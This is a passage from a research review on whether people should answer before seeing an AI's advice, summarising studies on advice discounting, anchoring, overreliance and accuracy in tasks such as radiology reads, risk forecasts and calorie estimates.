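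The break-even condition doesn't need to assume independence if researchers count the disagreements directly. Across the ten datasets, the person was wrong and the AI right in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. That gives a ratio of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 in the worked example. The values of H and F are less useful for comparing the two orders because they combine experiments in which people answered first with experiments that compared separate groups with and without advice. They therefore describe how people typically treat AI advice, not how answering first changes that treatment.

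The formula also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that each case has only two possible answers. In practice, a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up, so a hospital would have to give it more weight. And when a doctor chooses among ten diagnoses, the doctor and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another doesn't change the number of mistakes.

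### Is following the AI a bias?

In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) argues that when people learn that a generally accurate adviser disagrees with them, they have received evidence, and it is sensible to move towards the advice. Collins therefore rejects the view, often held by advocates of answering first, that the influence of the AI's answer is anchoring and that a good design should remove it.

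Collins's main example is a pair of experiments, published in 2022, in which Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and picked the training examples to match. In the second experiment, the AI was right only about 60% of the time in the main task. When it was wrong, workers who saw its advice did worse than workers who had none, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence that anchoring bias harms decisions.

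Collins replies that the workers had every reason to trust the AI. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time and believes that the AI is right 85% of the time should expect it to be right in 71% of their disagreements. If the AI is actually right 60% of the time, the figure is 39%, but the workers could not have known that. They could have avoided all harm from wrong advice only by ignoring the AI completely, and they would then have lost its help when it was right. When the AI was correct, workers with advice did much better than those without it. Collins also notes that whatever made workers follow less of the wrong advice made them follow less of the right advice too, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The break-even condition predicts this when the AI is about as accurate as the person and the rates of following right and wrong advice fall by similar amounts.

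In Collins's view, people usually move too little toward the AI's advice. He cites a 2024 review of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except in creative tasks. The person in the worked example with the 80% AI also moves too little, adopting only a third of the available corrections.

Some movement towards advice may still be anchoring rather than a sensible response. To test for this, researchers need to give participants advice that the participants know is worthless, so that there is nothing to learn from it. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) did this in the four experiments of *On the inability to ignore useless advice*. People still shifted their estimates towards the advice, even after the researchers allowed for any deliberate use of it. *Advice taking under uncertainty* reports a similar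 result from four experiments that presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary number. People gave the arbitrary number less weight, but it still influenced their judgments. Describing the adviser as a computer instead of a human made no difference.

Learning from feedback has the same weakness. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, had people choose between slot machines and rely on three computer-controlled informants to learn whether they had won. One informant always told the truth, one did so 75% of the time, and one 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. People knew these percentages. They learned most from the truthful informant, as they should, but in one of the two experiments they also learned from the 50% informant.

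Collins is right that a shift towards the AI's answer is not in itself a bias, but these experiments show that part of the shift can be. In Schultze and colleagues' experiments, the part due to anchoring did not depend on how good the advice was. Anchoring does little harm when the AI is reliable, and may even offset people's reluctance to change their minds, but it adds to overreliance when the AI is unreliable. Answering first may not remove it, since the people in those experiments had already made estimates of their own.

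### Losing the option of "I don't know"

The accuracy formula counts every answer as right or wrong, but a person can also decline to answer. A radiologist who is unsure can ask a colleague or order another scan. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they did not know. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the language model would almost always get them wrong.

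In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask it declined 6%. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Access to the AI also made people less accurate and more confident. In the next experiment, people with no money at stake got 28% of the questions right without the AI and 10% with it. Their average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

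Money helped only a little. Some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than 50% chance of being right. They asked the AI less often and got more questions right than people who had the AI but no money at stake. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, people with money at stake declined 39% of the questions if they had no AI and 7% if they had it. On these figures, people who saw the AI's answers lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question, compared with less than one cent for people who did not see them.

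Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. Collins's objection applies here too, because what is sensible depends on what people know, and anyone used to a chatbot that answers film questions well had some reason to trust this one. The researchers also put the questions to newer models such as GPT-5.5, which failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. But trust cannot be the whole explanation, because people became more careful when a mistake cost them money, even though the advice was the same. This suggests that they had doubts they otherwise did not act on.

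Nobody has shown how far these results extend to advice that is usually right, where answering more questions may be an improvement. But they suggest a possible benefit of answering first that is not counted in the accuracy formula. An attempt-first design could record "I don't know" before the AI's answer appears, so that a hospital could send the case to a second reader. None of the five experiments had people answer before the advice was available, so it is unknown whether they would stand by their "I don't know" after seeing a confident answer.

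## Does answering first make people discount the advice?

If answering first makes people more reluctant to change their minds, an attempt-first design is a poor fit for an accurate AI. This worry rests on three claims: people who already have a view discount advice, asking them to record that view makes them discount advice more, and the discounting makes their final answers less accurate. Any of these could be true without the others. Most of the evidence comes from judge-advisor experiments in which the adviser was another person.

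### How much weight people give to advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion, even when they noticed that the adviser was good. Advisers' reputations formed quickly, and good reputations seemed easier to lose than to gain.

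Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, with their own estimate and that of another student picked at random, and gave a final answer. They earned a bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. The average weight of advice was 0.27, meaning that students moved about 27% of the way from their own estimate towards the other student's. If one student guessed 1905 for the canal and the other guessed 1830, that weight would move the first student to about 1885. The midpoint, 1867 or 1868, would be closer to the correct date of 1869.

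The students and their advisers were about equally accurate, with average errors of 56 and 50 years, so the students had little reason to favour their own answers. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate that the best weight averaged 0.44. Twenty-eight of the 30 students gave advice an average weight below one half.

Later work also finds egocentric discounting, the tendency to give advice less weight than one's own judgment. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, they moved 32% of the way from their first answer to the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. *Advice taking in medical decision making*, a recent review, calls egocentric discounting one of the most consistent findings in this research.

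These averages can misrepresent how people use a single piece of advice. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the individual weights were 0.3 or lower, 22% were 0.7 or higher, and only 20% lay in between. A student with an average of 0.27 may have kept most answers and adopted a few pieces of advice almost completely. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies into keeping the first answer, adopting the advice and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people kept their first answer more often than they compromised.

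A radiologist who must mark a finding as present or absent cannot move partway toward the advice. Someone who would move 30% of the way on a numerical scale must either keep their first answer or reverse it, so a mild preference for their own view can look like a complete refusal of the advice.

### Why people favour their own opinion

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. A student who dates the Suez Canal from a half-remembered history lesson knows where that guess came from, but not why the adviser said 1830. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more reasons for their own answer. Yaniv found this pattern, with the more accurate half of the students giving advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33.

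A second experiment, with 48 students, varied how far the advice was from the student's own estimate. Better-informed students gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 but distant advice only 0.17. The others gave advice a weight of about 0.5 at every distance. The better-informed students therefore discounted advice most when it was furthest from their own estimate, which is when at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong.

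In a third experiment, however, the 76 students could partly tell which advice to follow, although they received no feedback. A computer produced the advice by adding a fixed number of years to the student's estimate or subtracting it, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth. Better-informed students gave this helpful advice an average weight of 0.31 and the misleading advice 0.23. For the other students, the average weights were 0.37 and 0.32.

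People might also keep their answers to be consistent, because they think they are better judges than others, or because their first number acts as an anchor. Yaniv doubts that consistency explains much, because the students worked alone at a computer, did not have to justify their answers, and earned money for being right. He also argues that a general bias in their own favour would not explain why the students responded to the quality of the advice and to their own knowledge.

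These arguments are good for laboratory experiments but apply poorly to hospitals. Yaniv himself lists having to justify decisions and admit past mistakes among the reasons people stick to a position. A radiologist's first reading may stay in a file where colleagues can see it, so the wish to stay consistent could matter more at work than it did in these experiments.

Why people discount advice matters for the design of decision aids. If they discount it because they know their own reasons, they will do so as soon as they have looked at the case, whether or not anyone asks for an answer. If the cause is consistency or anchoring, recording an answer should make them discount the advice more.

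### Estimating calories without knowing the food

In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) kept some participants from forming a view of their own. Participants estimated the calories in various foods and earned a bonus for accuracy. In the first of three studies, 34 students saw the name of the food, such as an orange, and recorded an estimate. They then saw five estimates by other people, drawn at random from a pool of 100, and gave a final answer. Another 33 students were not told what the food was. They saw a question such as "What is the calorie value of 'D'?" with six estimates by people who had known what "D" was.

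The students who knew the food started with an average error of 91.2 calories, and the advice reduced it to 76.2. The students who did not know the food had a lower average error, 66.0. They spread their attention fairly evenly over the six estimates, while those who knew the food kept their own first answer in 52.5% of cases. Averaging the six estimates would have given an error of about 55, lower than either group's. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also calculated that averaging two randomly chosen opinions gives an error of 74.1, which is slightly better than the students who knew the food did with six opinions, including their own.

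The second study tested whether asking for a first estimate caused the gap. Forty-five students saw the name of the food together with six other people's estimates and gave only a final answer. They still did worse than the 44 students who did not know the food, by almost the same margin as in the first study. If people formed a view only when asked for one, the two groups should have done equally well.

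| | Study 1: first estimate recorded | Study 2: no first estimate | Study 3: no first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of people who knew the food | 76.2 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| Average error of people who did not | 66.0 | 66.1 | 63.9, then 66.2 after learning the name |
| Average error from simply averaging the opinions | about 55 | about 54 | about 57 |
| Confidence of people who knew the food | 56% | 56% | 58% |
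| Confidence of people who did not | 47% | 48% | 44%, then 60% after learning the name |

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people silently form an estimate as soon as they know which food they are judging, then prefer advisers whose estimates are close to their own. This fits better with the idea that people discount advice because they have access to their own reasons than with the idea that a recorded number anchors them.

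The third study, with 92 people, changed the order. Some participants estimated a food's calories from five other people's opinions before learning what the food was. They then changed their answer in about 80% of cases, by an average of 56 calories over all the questions, yet their error hardly rose. They were still more accurate than people who had known the food from the start. Learning the food's name after combining the advice therefore did little harm to accuracy, but it did not improve it either, although it raised their confidence from 44% to 60%.

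The almost identical errors of 76.2 and 76.0 are only weak evidence that recording an estimate makes no difference, because they come from two studies with different students. Nobody randomly assigned students to record an estimate or not, and groups of 34 and 45 are too small to rule out a modest effect. The students in the second study also had one more outside opinion. They had practised by recording estimates for five other foods, which may have encouraged them to keep making estimates in their heads.

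The larger gap, between people who knew what the food was and people who did not, comes from proper random assignment, but it is less relevant to decision aids because no hospital would hide the X-ray from the radiologist. People who did not know the food did well because they had five or six opinions whose errors partly cancelled out. With a single adviser, they could only have copied the answer, and a single opinion was wrong by 91.2 calories on average. With a single AI, the equivalent would be accepting whatever it recommends. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also accept that suspending judgment matters less when the person deciding has more expertise than the advisers.

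### What recording an answer changes

Three research groups have directly compared people who recorded an estimate before seeing advice with people who did not. Their results conflict on whether recording an estimate first makes people use the advice less.

In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) asked students at the University of Waterloo to estimate when 100 historical events happened. In their third experiment, 44 students gave an estimate, saw another student's and then gave a final answer. Another 44 saw another student's estimate first, then said what they would have guessed without it, and then gave a final answer that could take it into account.

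Students who saw the advice first could not work out what they would have thought without it. When they tried, their estimates averaged 22 years from the advice, compared with 57 years for students who answered before seeing it. (These averages limit the influence of a few very large gaps.) Students who saw the advice first also gave final answers closer to it, 14 years away compared with 22. But both groups gave their own estimate more weight than the advice. The weight of advice was about 0.32 for students who saw it first and 0.38 for the others, a difference that could have been due to chance.

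Both groups discounted the advice to a similar extent, but they started from different estimates. Suppose someone would have guessed 100 alone, and the advice is 200. If seeing the advice first pulls their "own" guess to 130, and they then move 30% of the remaining distance, they end at 151. They believe they gave the advice a weight of 0.3, but its real weight is 0.51. Someone who recorded 100 first and also moved 30% of the way would end at 130. Koehler and Beauregard point out that this unnoticed pull might make people's answers more accurate by offsetting their usual discounting.

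Seeing advice first pulls people's answers toward it, and they then mistake the resulting agreement for confirmation. Koehler and Beauregard asked students how likely it was that the true date lay within a certain range around the advice. Students who had seen the advice first gave an average answer of 54%, and the others gave 49%. The range contained the true date for only 15 of the 100 events.

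Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found the opposite for sensible advice. In five studies, people who saw the advice first gave fewer answers close to it than people who first made their own estimate. In one of these studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Half received advice before they saw the photograph, and the other half guessed first. The advice supposedly came from another survey taker, but was really the median guess of a separate group.

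People who saw the advice before judging a face's age tended to settle on an age slightly above or below the one advised. They were also less confident in the advice, and Rader and colleagues found that they judged it less favourably and looked for more clues of their own. When people guessed first, many found that the advice nearly matched their guess, which gave them confidence in the advice. If it was very different, they tended to ignore it.

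In *A Holistic Bayesian Approach to Addressing Measurement Reactivity*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) showed people pictures of 40 meals and asked them to estimate the calories in each. One group of 196 people always recorded an estimate before seeing the advice, a second group of 148 did so for only some meals, and a third group of 52 never did. Himmelstein and Budescu then estimated the missing first answers statistically. Someone who guesses high for several meals will probably guess high for similar ones, and they used the answers of people who had recorded every estimate to measure how closely the guesses were related.

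By this method, people used the advice more often and gave it more weight when they had not recorded an estimate. The result depends on how well the statistical model fills in the missing estimates. In simulations with known answers, the method reliably recovered the group pattern, so it is reasonable evidence about the average but weaker evidence about any one person.

Himmelstein and Budescu suggest that Rader and colleagues may have found something different because people think they know more about age than about calories. If so, people judging age from a face have more to set against the advice, and seeing the advice first gives them something to argue with. A radiologist looking at an X-ray is probably more like someone looking at a face than someone guessing calories. But nobody has shown that this difference between the tasks caused the different results.

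*The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2026) reports a further experiment, in which people forecast probabilities. It found that those who did not record a forecast before seeing the advice showed a hidden confirmation bias, which made their judgments less accurate. They apparently let an unstated leaning influence how they treated the advice. *Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief* (Himmelstein, 2023) also found that recording a forecast changed how people used advice about baseball games. The usual account, in which people keep their forecast, adopt the advice or compromise, described those results poorly.

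In all these experiments, people answered with numbers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite a 2003 study by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people who had first chosen one of three options made less use of other group members' opinions. That task is closer to a doctor choosing among diagnoses, and the result favours the view that committing early makes people use advice less.

### When discounting makes answers less accurate

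Discounting advice from an equally good adviser makes people's answers only slightly less accurate. In Yaniv's first experiment, the advice reduced the average error by 20%, from 56.2 to 44.8 years, even though students gave it too little weight. Yaniv calculated that raising every weight by 0.17, the difference between the actual and the best average weight, would have reduced errors by only another 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance.

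The reason is mathematical. Under the assumptions behind the best weight (independent errors, and no tendency to guess high or low), a weight of advice w gives:

final mean squared error = (1 − w)² × judge's mean squared error + w² × adviser's mean squared error

When the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, giving the advice a weight of 0.27 leaves 61% of the judge's squared error, and the best weight, 0.5, leaves 50%. After taking square roots, the typical error falls by 22% with a weight of 0.27 and by 29% with a weight of 0.5. Most of the benefit comes from giving the second opinion some weight, and the exact amount matters less.

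The calculation changes when either the judge or the adviser is much more accurate than the other. The table shows the typical remaining error as a percentage of the judge's error without advice.

| Adviser's typical error | Best weight | Error left at weight 0.3 | Error left at weight 0.5 | Error left at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the judge's | 0.8 | 72% | 56% | 45% |
| Same as the judge's | 0.5 | 76% | 71% | 71% |
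| Twice the judge's | 0.2 | 92% | 112% | 89% |

Someone who gives an AI's answer a weight of 0.3 when its errors are half as large as their own ends up with 72% of their original error. Adopting the AI's answer outright would leave 50%. If the AI's errors are twice as large as the person's, a weight of 0.3 is nearly ideal, and averaging the two answers equally would make the person less accurate than they were alone. Discounting advice also sacrifices more accuracy when there are several advisers, as the calorie studies show.

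The table is based on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent of the adviser's, which is harder to achieve if the judge has already seen the advice. Recording an answer first protects that independence, and the benefit can outweigh the harm from discounting the advice. Rader and colleagues tested accuracy with 1,232 people, some of whom received misleading advice about the ages of people in photographs. For example, they might learn that another survey taker had guessed that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60.

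According to the Association for Psychological Science, people who saw bad advice before guessing stayed too close to it and became less accurate. They also did worse with good advice, because they moved their answers away from it. People who guessed first were more accurate overall, although both groups did better than people who had no advice. This is the best evidence here for answering first, but it comes from a task that most people can do fairly well, with advice that was sometimes wildly wrong. If an AI were wrong less often, or by smaller amounts, answering first would protect people from less error.

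### AI advice compared with human advice

People may treat advice from software differently from advice from another person. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg et al., 2019) found that, in most of its experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, whether they were estimating numbers from a picture or forecasting which songs would be popular. For years, researchers had expected people to distrust software, particularly after seeing it make a mistake.

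Two exceptions in that work are especially relevant to attempt-first designs. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of between the algorithm's and another person's. It also weakened among professionals who regularly made forecasts. They relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Research as a whole does not show a clear advantage for either computer or human advisers. The experiments in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, for example, found no difference between the two.

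Other evidence suggests that people prefer human advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect" when people had to decide whether to follow the advice rather than just evaluate it.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a city manager who makes a forecast, receives advice and forecasts again. When two AI systems advised them, people gave their first forecast about a third of the weight in their second. Simply averaging their first forecast with the two pieces of advice would also give it a third, so as a group they did not favour their own opinion much.

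People's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and the differences could have been due to chance. Among those who received advice, the amount they first had in mind strongly predicted their final amount.

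A donation has no right answer, so this experiment cannot show whether people gave the advice too little weight. The chatbot also mostly endorsed what people already planned, so they had little to resist. But the gap between ratings and behaviour is consistent with *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), which found that people's preference for one kind of adviser did not predict whether or how they used its advice.

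*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) has the largest set of judgments about AI advice, with 60,252 pairs of answers from 377 people in the United States. Participants looked at a photograph and gave the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then gave its recommendation, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. On average, they moved seven percentage points towards the recommendation.

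Participants in the study by Kovach and colleagues changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted someone who had been nearly certain, and hardly at all when it agreed with such a person. The pattern was the same whether or not people knew how accurate the AI was. This need not conflict with Yaniv's finding that well-informed students gave distant advice less weight. Weight is the share of the distance to the advice that people cover, whereas Kovach and colleagues measured how far people moved, and someone who starts at 5% has much further to go than someone who starts at 45%. Since the AI gave no probability of its own, the weight of its advice cannot be calculated in the usual way. The results show that people still respond to an AI after recording an answer, even a confident one.

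### Which claims stand

There is good evidence that people who already have a view discount advice, at least from advisers who are about as accurate as they are. People can discount AI advice too, as Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, although the amount varies. The evidence that recording the view increases the discounting is much weaker. Recording it increased discounting when people estimated calories and historical dates, but reduced it when they received sensible advice about people's ages. Whether discounting lowers accuracy depends on how good the adviser is.

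Showing the advice first may therefore not prevent people from discounting it. A radiologist starts to form a view on opening the image and may defend it whether or not it has been recorded, whereas a pupil who has never heard of the standard deviation has no view until asked to attempt a problem. If the veterinary radiologists at Mars rarely revised their provisional readings, that alone would not show that recording the readings was the reason.

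## Does answering first make final decisions more accurate, and at what cost?

A few experiments have compared answering before seeing an AI's advice with answering after, giving similar people the same cases and the same advice. None found a large difference in overall accuracy. Several found that people who answer first make different mistakes, because they follow both right and wrong advice less often. They also tend to rate the AI lower.

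### Forecasts about defendants and borrowers

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two prediction tasks done by people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In one task, 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. In the other, 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person read short profiles of 40 real cases. A statistical model, similar to those courts and lenders use, also estimated the risk in each case.

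Green and Chen randomly assigned people to six designs. Some people worked without the model and some saw its estimate beside the profile. Others gave an estimate, saw the model's and then estimated again. People earned more money for better forecasts, according to this rule:

score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the arrest, missed court date or default happened, and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.91 if the borrower repays the loan and 0.51 if the borrower defaults. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.75 without reading any profiles.

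| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Advice-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Attempt-first, before seeing the model's estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Attempt-first, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People without the model did hardly better than if they had always answered 50%. The attempt-first design produced better forecasts than any other design in both tasks, though they were still worse than the model's. Its lead over the advice-first design was only about 0.01. If the order made no difference, gaps at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time for defendants and 2% for loans. Green and Chen tested several designs at once, so neither result is strong evidence alone, but both favor the attempt-first design.

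The gain came partly from better first answers. People in the attempt-first group outperformed people who never saw the model, even though both groups were judging the case unaided at that point. The attempt-first group's first answers about defendants improved over the 40 cases, and those about loans improved sharply after the first case. Green and Chen conclude that people had learned from the model's estimates for earlier cases.

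This improvement in people's own forecasts resembles the benefit that the education argument promises, but it does not show that they became better at judging the advice. People in the attempt-first group did not rely more on the model where its estimates were more accurate, and those who had seen it perform better tended to rate it as less accurate. The advice-first group may also have learned from the model, but they never recorded an unaided answer that could show it.

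Another of the six designs was more like a lesson because people learned the outcome after each forecast, though they still saw the advice first. They scored 0.751 for defendants and 0.779 for loans, lower than people who saw the model's estimate without this feedback. Many had started to answer 0% or 100%. True feedback can mislead people who are estimating a probability because the outcome of a single case, unlike a teacher's correction, doesn't give the right answer. A borrower with a 10% risk of default will sometimes default, even though 10% was a good forecast.

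Answering first also reduced a racial difference in how people used the model. Among people who learned the outcomes, forecasts averaged 1.3 percentage points above the model's estimates for black defendants and 2.8 points below them for white defendants, a gap of 4.1 points. The gap was 2.3 points without that feedback and 0.6 points among people who answered first.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, ran a similar comparison and found nearly identical performance with the two orders. People on Mechanical Turk read descriptions of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be arrested again within three years, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. Both groups did worse than the model. The earlier gain was so small that a second experiment could easily miss it.

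The people who answered first ended up closer to the model's estimates than the people who saw the estimates from the start. Anchoring on the AI would have produced the opposite, and the result surprised the researchers. Rader and colleagues similarly found that participants stayed further from sensible advice when they saw it first.

People moved their probability estimates considerably towards the model's but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions. One reason may be that they saw only the model's percentage. Another is that many predicted an arrest even when they put its chance well below 50%, so lowering their estimate did not always change their prediction. An aid can therefore clearly influence people's estimates while hardly affecting their decisions.

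### Meals, and people who enjoy thinking

Advocates of answering first most readily cite the experiment on carbohydrates in meals by Buçinca and colleagues, but it does not isolate that design. The main analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two of the study's designs. It combined the results for three cognitive forcing designs, in which people decided first, waited 30 seconds or requested advice. It compared this group with two advice-first designs that showed an explanation immediately, one of which also stated the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The researchers found no significant differences among the three cognitive forcing designs.

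| Share of questions on which people found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates | No AI | Advice-first | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time in the advice-first designs and 48% under cognitive forcing. Overreliance clearly fell, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, the averages imply that people were right roughly 72% of the time in the advice-first designs and 67% under cognitive forcing. Accuracy therefore rose by 19 points on a quarter of the questions and fell by about five points on the other three quarters, which nearly cancel out.

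People also had to choose a good replacement for the ingredient, which was much harder. They succeeded at the whole task in 35% of cases with advice first and 33% with cognitive forcing. When the AI was wrong, they succeeded in 3% and 9% of cases, compared with 18% for people with no AI. Cognitive forcing therefore prevented only part of the damage from wrong advice. The AI alone would have succeeded in 75% of cases, more than any group.

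Users rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not find the task more difficult. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it, though chance could explain both differences. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues then split people into halves by need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Under cognitive forcing, the rate of finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong rose from 8% to 29% in the half who enjoy such thinking more, and from 9% to 26% in the other half. On the whole task, only the first group clearly improved, from 2% to 11%. That group also rated their trust in the system and their wish to use it lower under cognitive forcing, while the other group's ratings did not clearly change.

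### Veterinary radiologists

In their dog X-ray experiment, Fogliato and colleagues tested the two orders on 19 professional radiologists. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis first. Half of each group had at least nine years of experience. Between 10 and 13 other radiologists had already labelled the same images, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had marked it. The researchers chose images that these experts had disagreed about.

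| | Advice-first | Attempt-first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Present findings that were missed | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Absent findings marked as present | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% | – |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% | – |
| Images for which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% | – |
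| Rating of the AI's help with speed, out of 7 | 4.2 | 2.5 | – |

The overall accuracy figures look high because most findings were absent. The finding was present in only 91 of the 1,320 combinations of image and finding, so someone who marked everything absent would have scored 93%, more than either group of radiologists. The results for the clearest findings, on which the lead radiologist expected the least disagreement, are more informative. For these findings, answering first raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of these findings. None of the differences in accuracy is large enough to rule out chance.

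The radiologists who answered first changed 70 of their 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's output. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one that it had not flagged. The 70 changes equal about 5% of the number of initial disagreements with the AI, far below the rates at which people adopted opposing advice in the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues.

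Recording an answer first can account for only a small part of this reluctance. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. The difference was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but most of the disagreement remained even when radiologists had not recorded an answer before seeing the output.

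Fogliato and colleagues used the red triangles to test for anchoring. A finding that the AI rated at 60% had a triangle and one rated at 59% did not, although the two figures mean almost the same. Advice-first radiologists marked 20% of findings as present when the AI's figure was between 55% and 59%, and 48% when it was between 60% and 65%. For the attempt-first group, the shares were 25% and 40%. The estimated jump at the 60% threshold was 24 percentage points for the advice-first group and 11 for the attempt-first group.

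Collins argues that moving towards an accurate adviser is a sensible response to evidence, but this pattern is hard to explain that way. The triangle strongly influenced radiologists even though it added little information to the percentage already on the screen. The influence was weaker where more was at stake. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, radiologists marked it as present in 67% of cases when they saw the advice first and 65% when they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

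A less obvious disadvantage of answering first was that radiologists were less inclined to seek a second opinion when the AI contradicted them. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, the advice-first group wanted a colleague's view in 11% of cases and the attempt-first group in 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. The advice-first group seems to have treated disagreement as a reason to check. An attempt-first design could in principle preserve people's doubts by recording them before the advice appears, but it did not lead to more requests for help in this experiment. Some radiologists never asked at all, so these averages depend heavily on a few people.

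Radiologists who answered first also rated the AI lower for helping their accuracy (3.1 out of 7, compared with 4.4) and their confidence (3.0, compared with 4.3). Several disliked dealing with false alarms, and one called ignoring them "an extra step". The low ratings seem fair, because the radiologists had changed almost none of their answers and so the AI had done little for them.

The study was small, and the researchers had calculated beforehand that it had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. The radiologists saw one image per dog, without the dog's history, and knew that their answers would not affect its treatment.

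### Judging defendants with a mistaken AI

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that seem to favour answering first much more strongly. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements, all pointing to guilt or all to innocence, though two of them were less clear. An invented AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Nobody told the participants how accurate it was.

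Everyone answered each case twice. On one screen, they saw the AI's rating and could confirm it or change it to high, medium or low. On the other, they gave their own judgment on a screen that didn't show the rating. Half saw the AI's rating first, and the other half gave their own judgment first.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first gave the right answer on the screen without the AI, compared with 37% of those who had already seen its rating. Agudo and colleagues emphasise this result, but it compares people who had not yet seen any advice with people who had. It shows that wrong advice continues to affect people after it leaves the screen, but not that answering first protects them once they see the advice. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the people who had already seen its ratings judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged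 first.

The decisions people made while they could see the wrong rating are a better test. Of those who had judged first, 43% were right, compared with 34% of those who had not, and chance could explain the difference. The groups' final answers were also similarly accurate, with 43% right in the group that judged first and 37% in the other.

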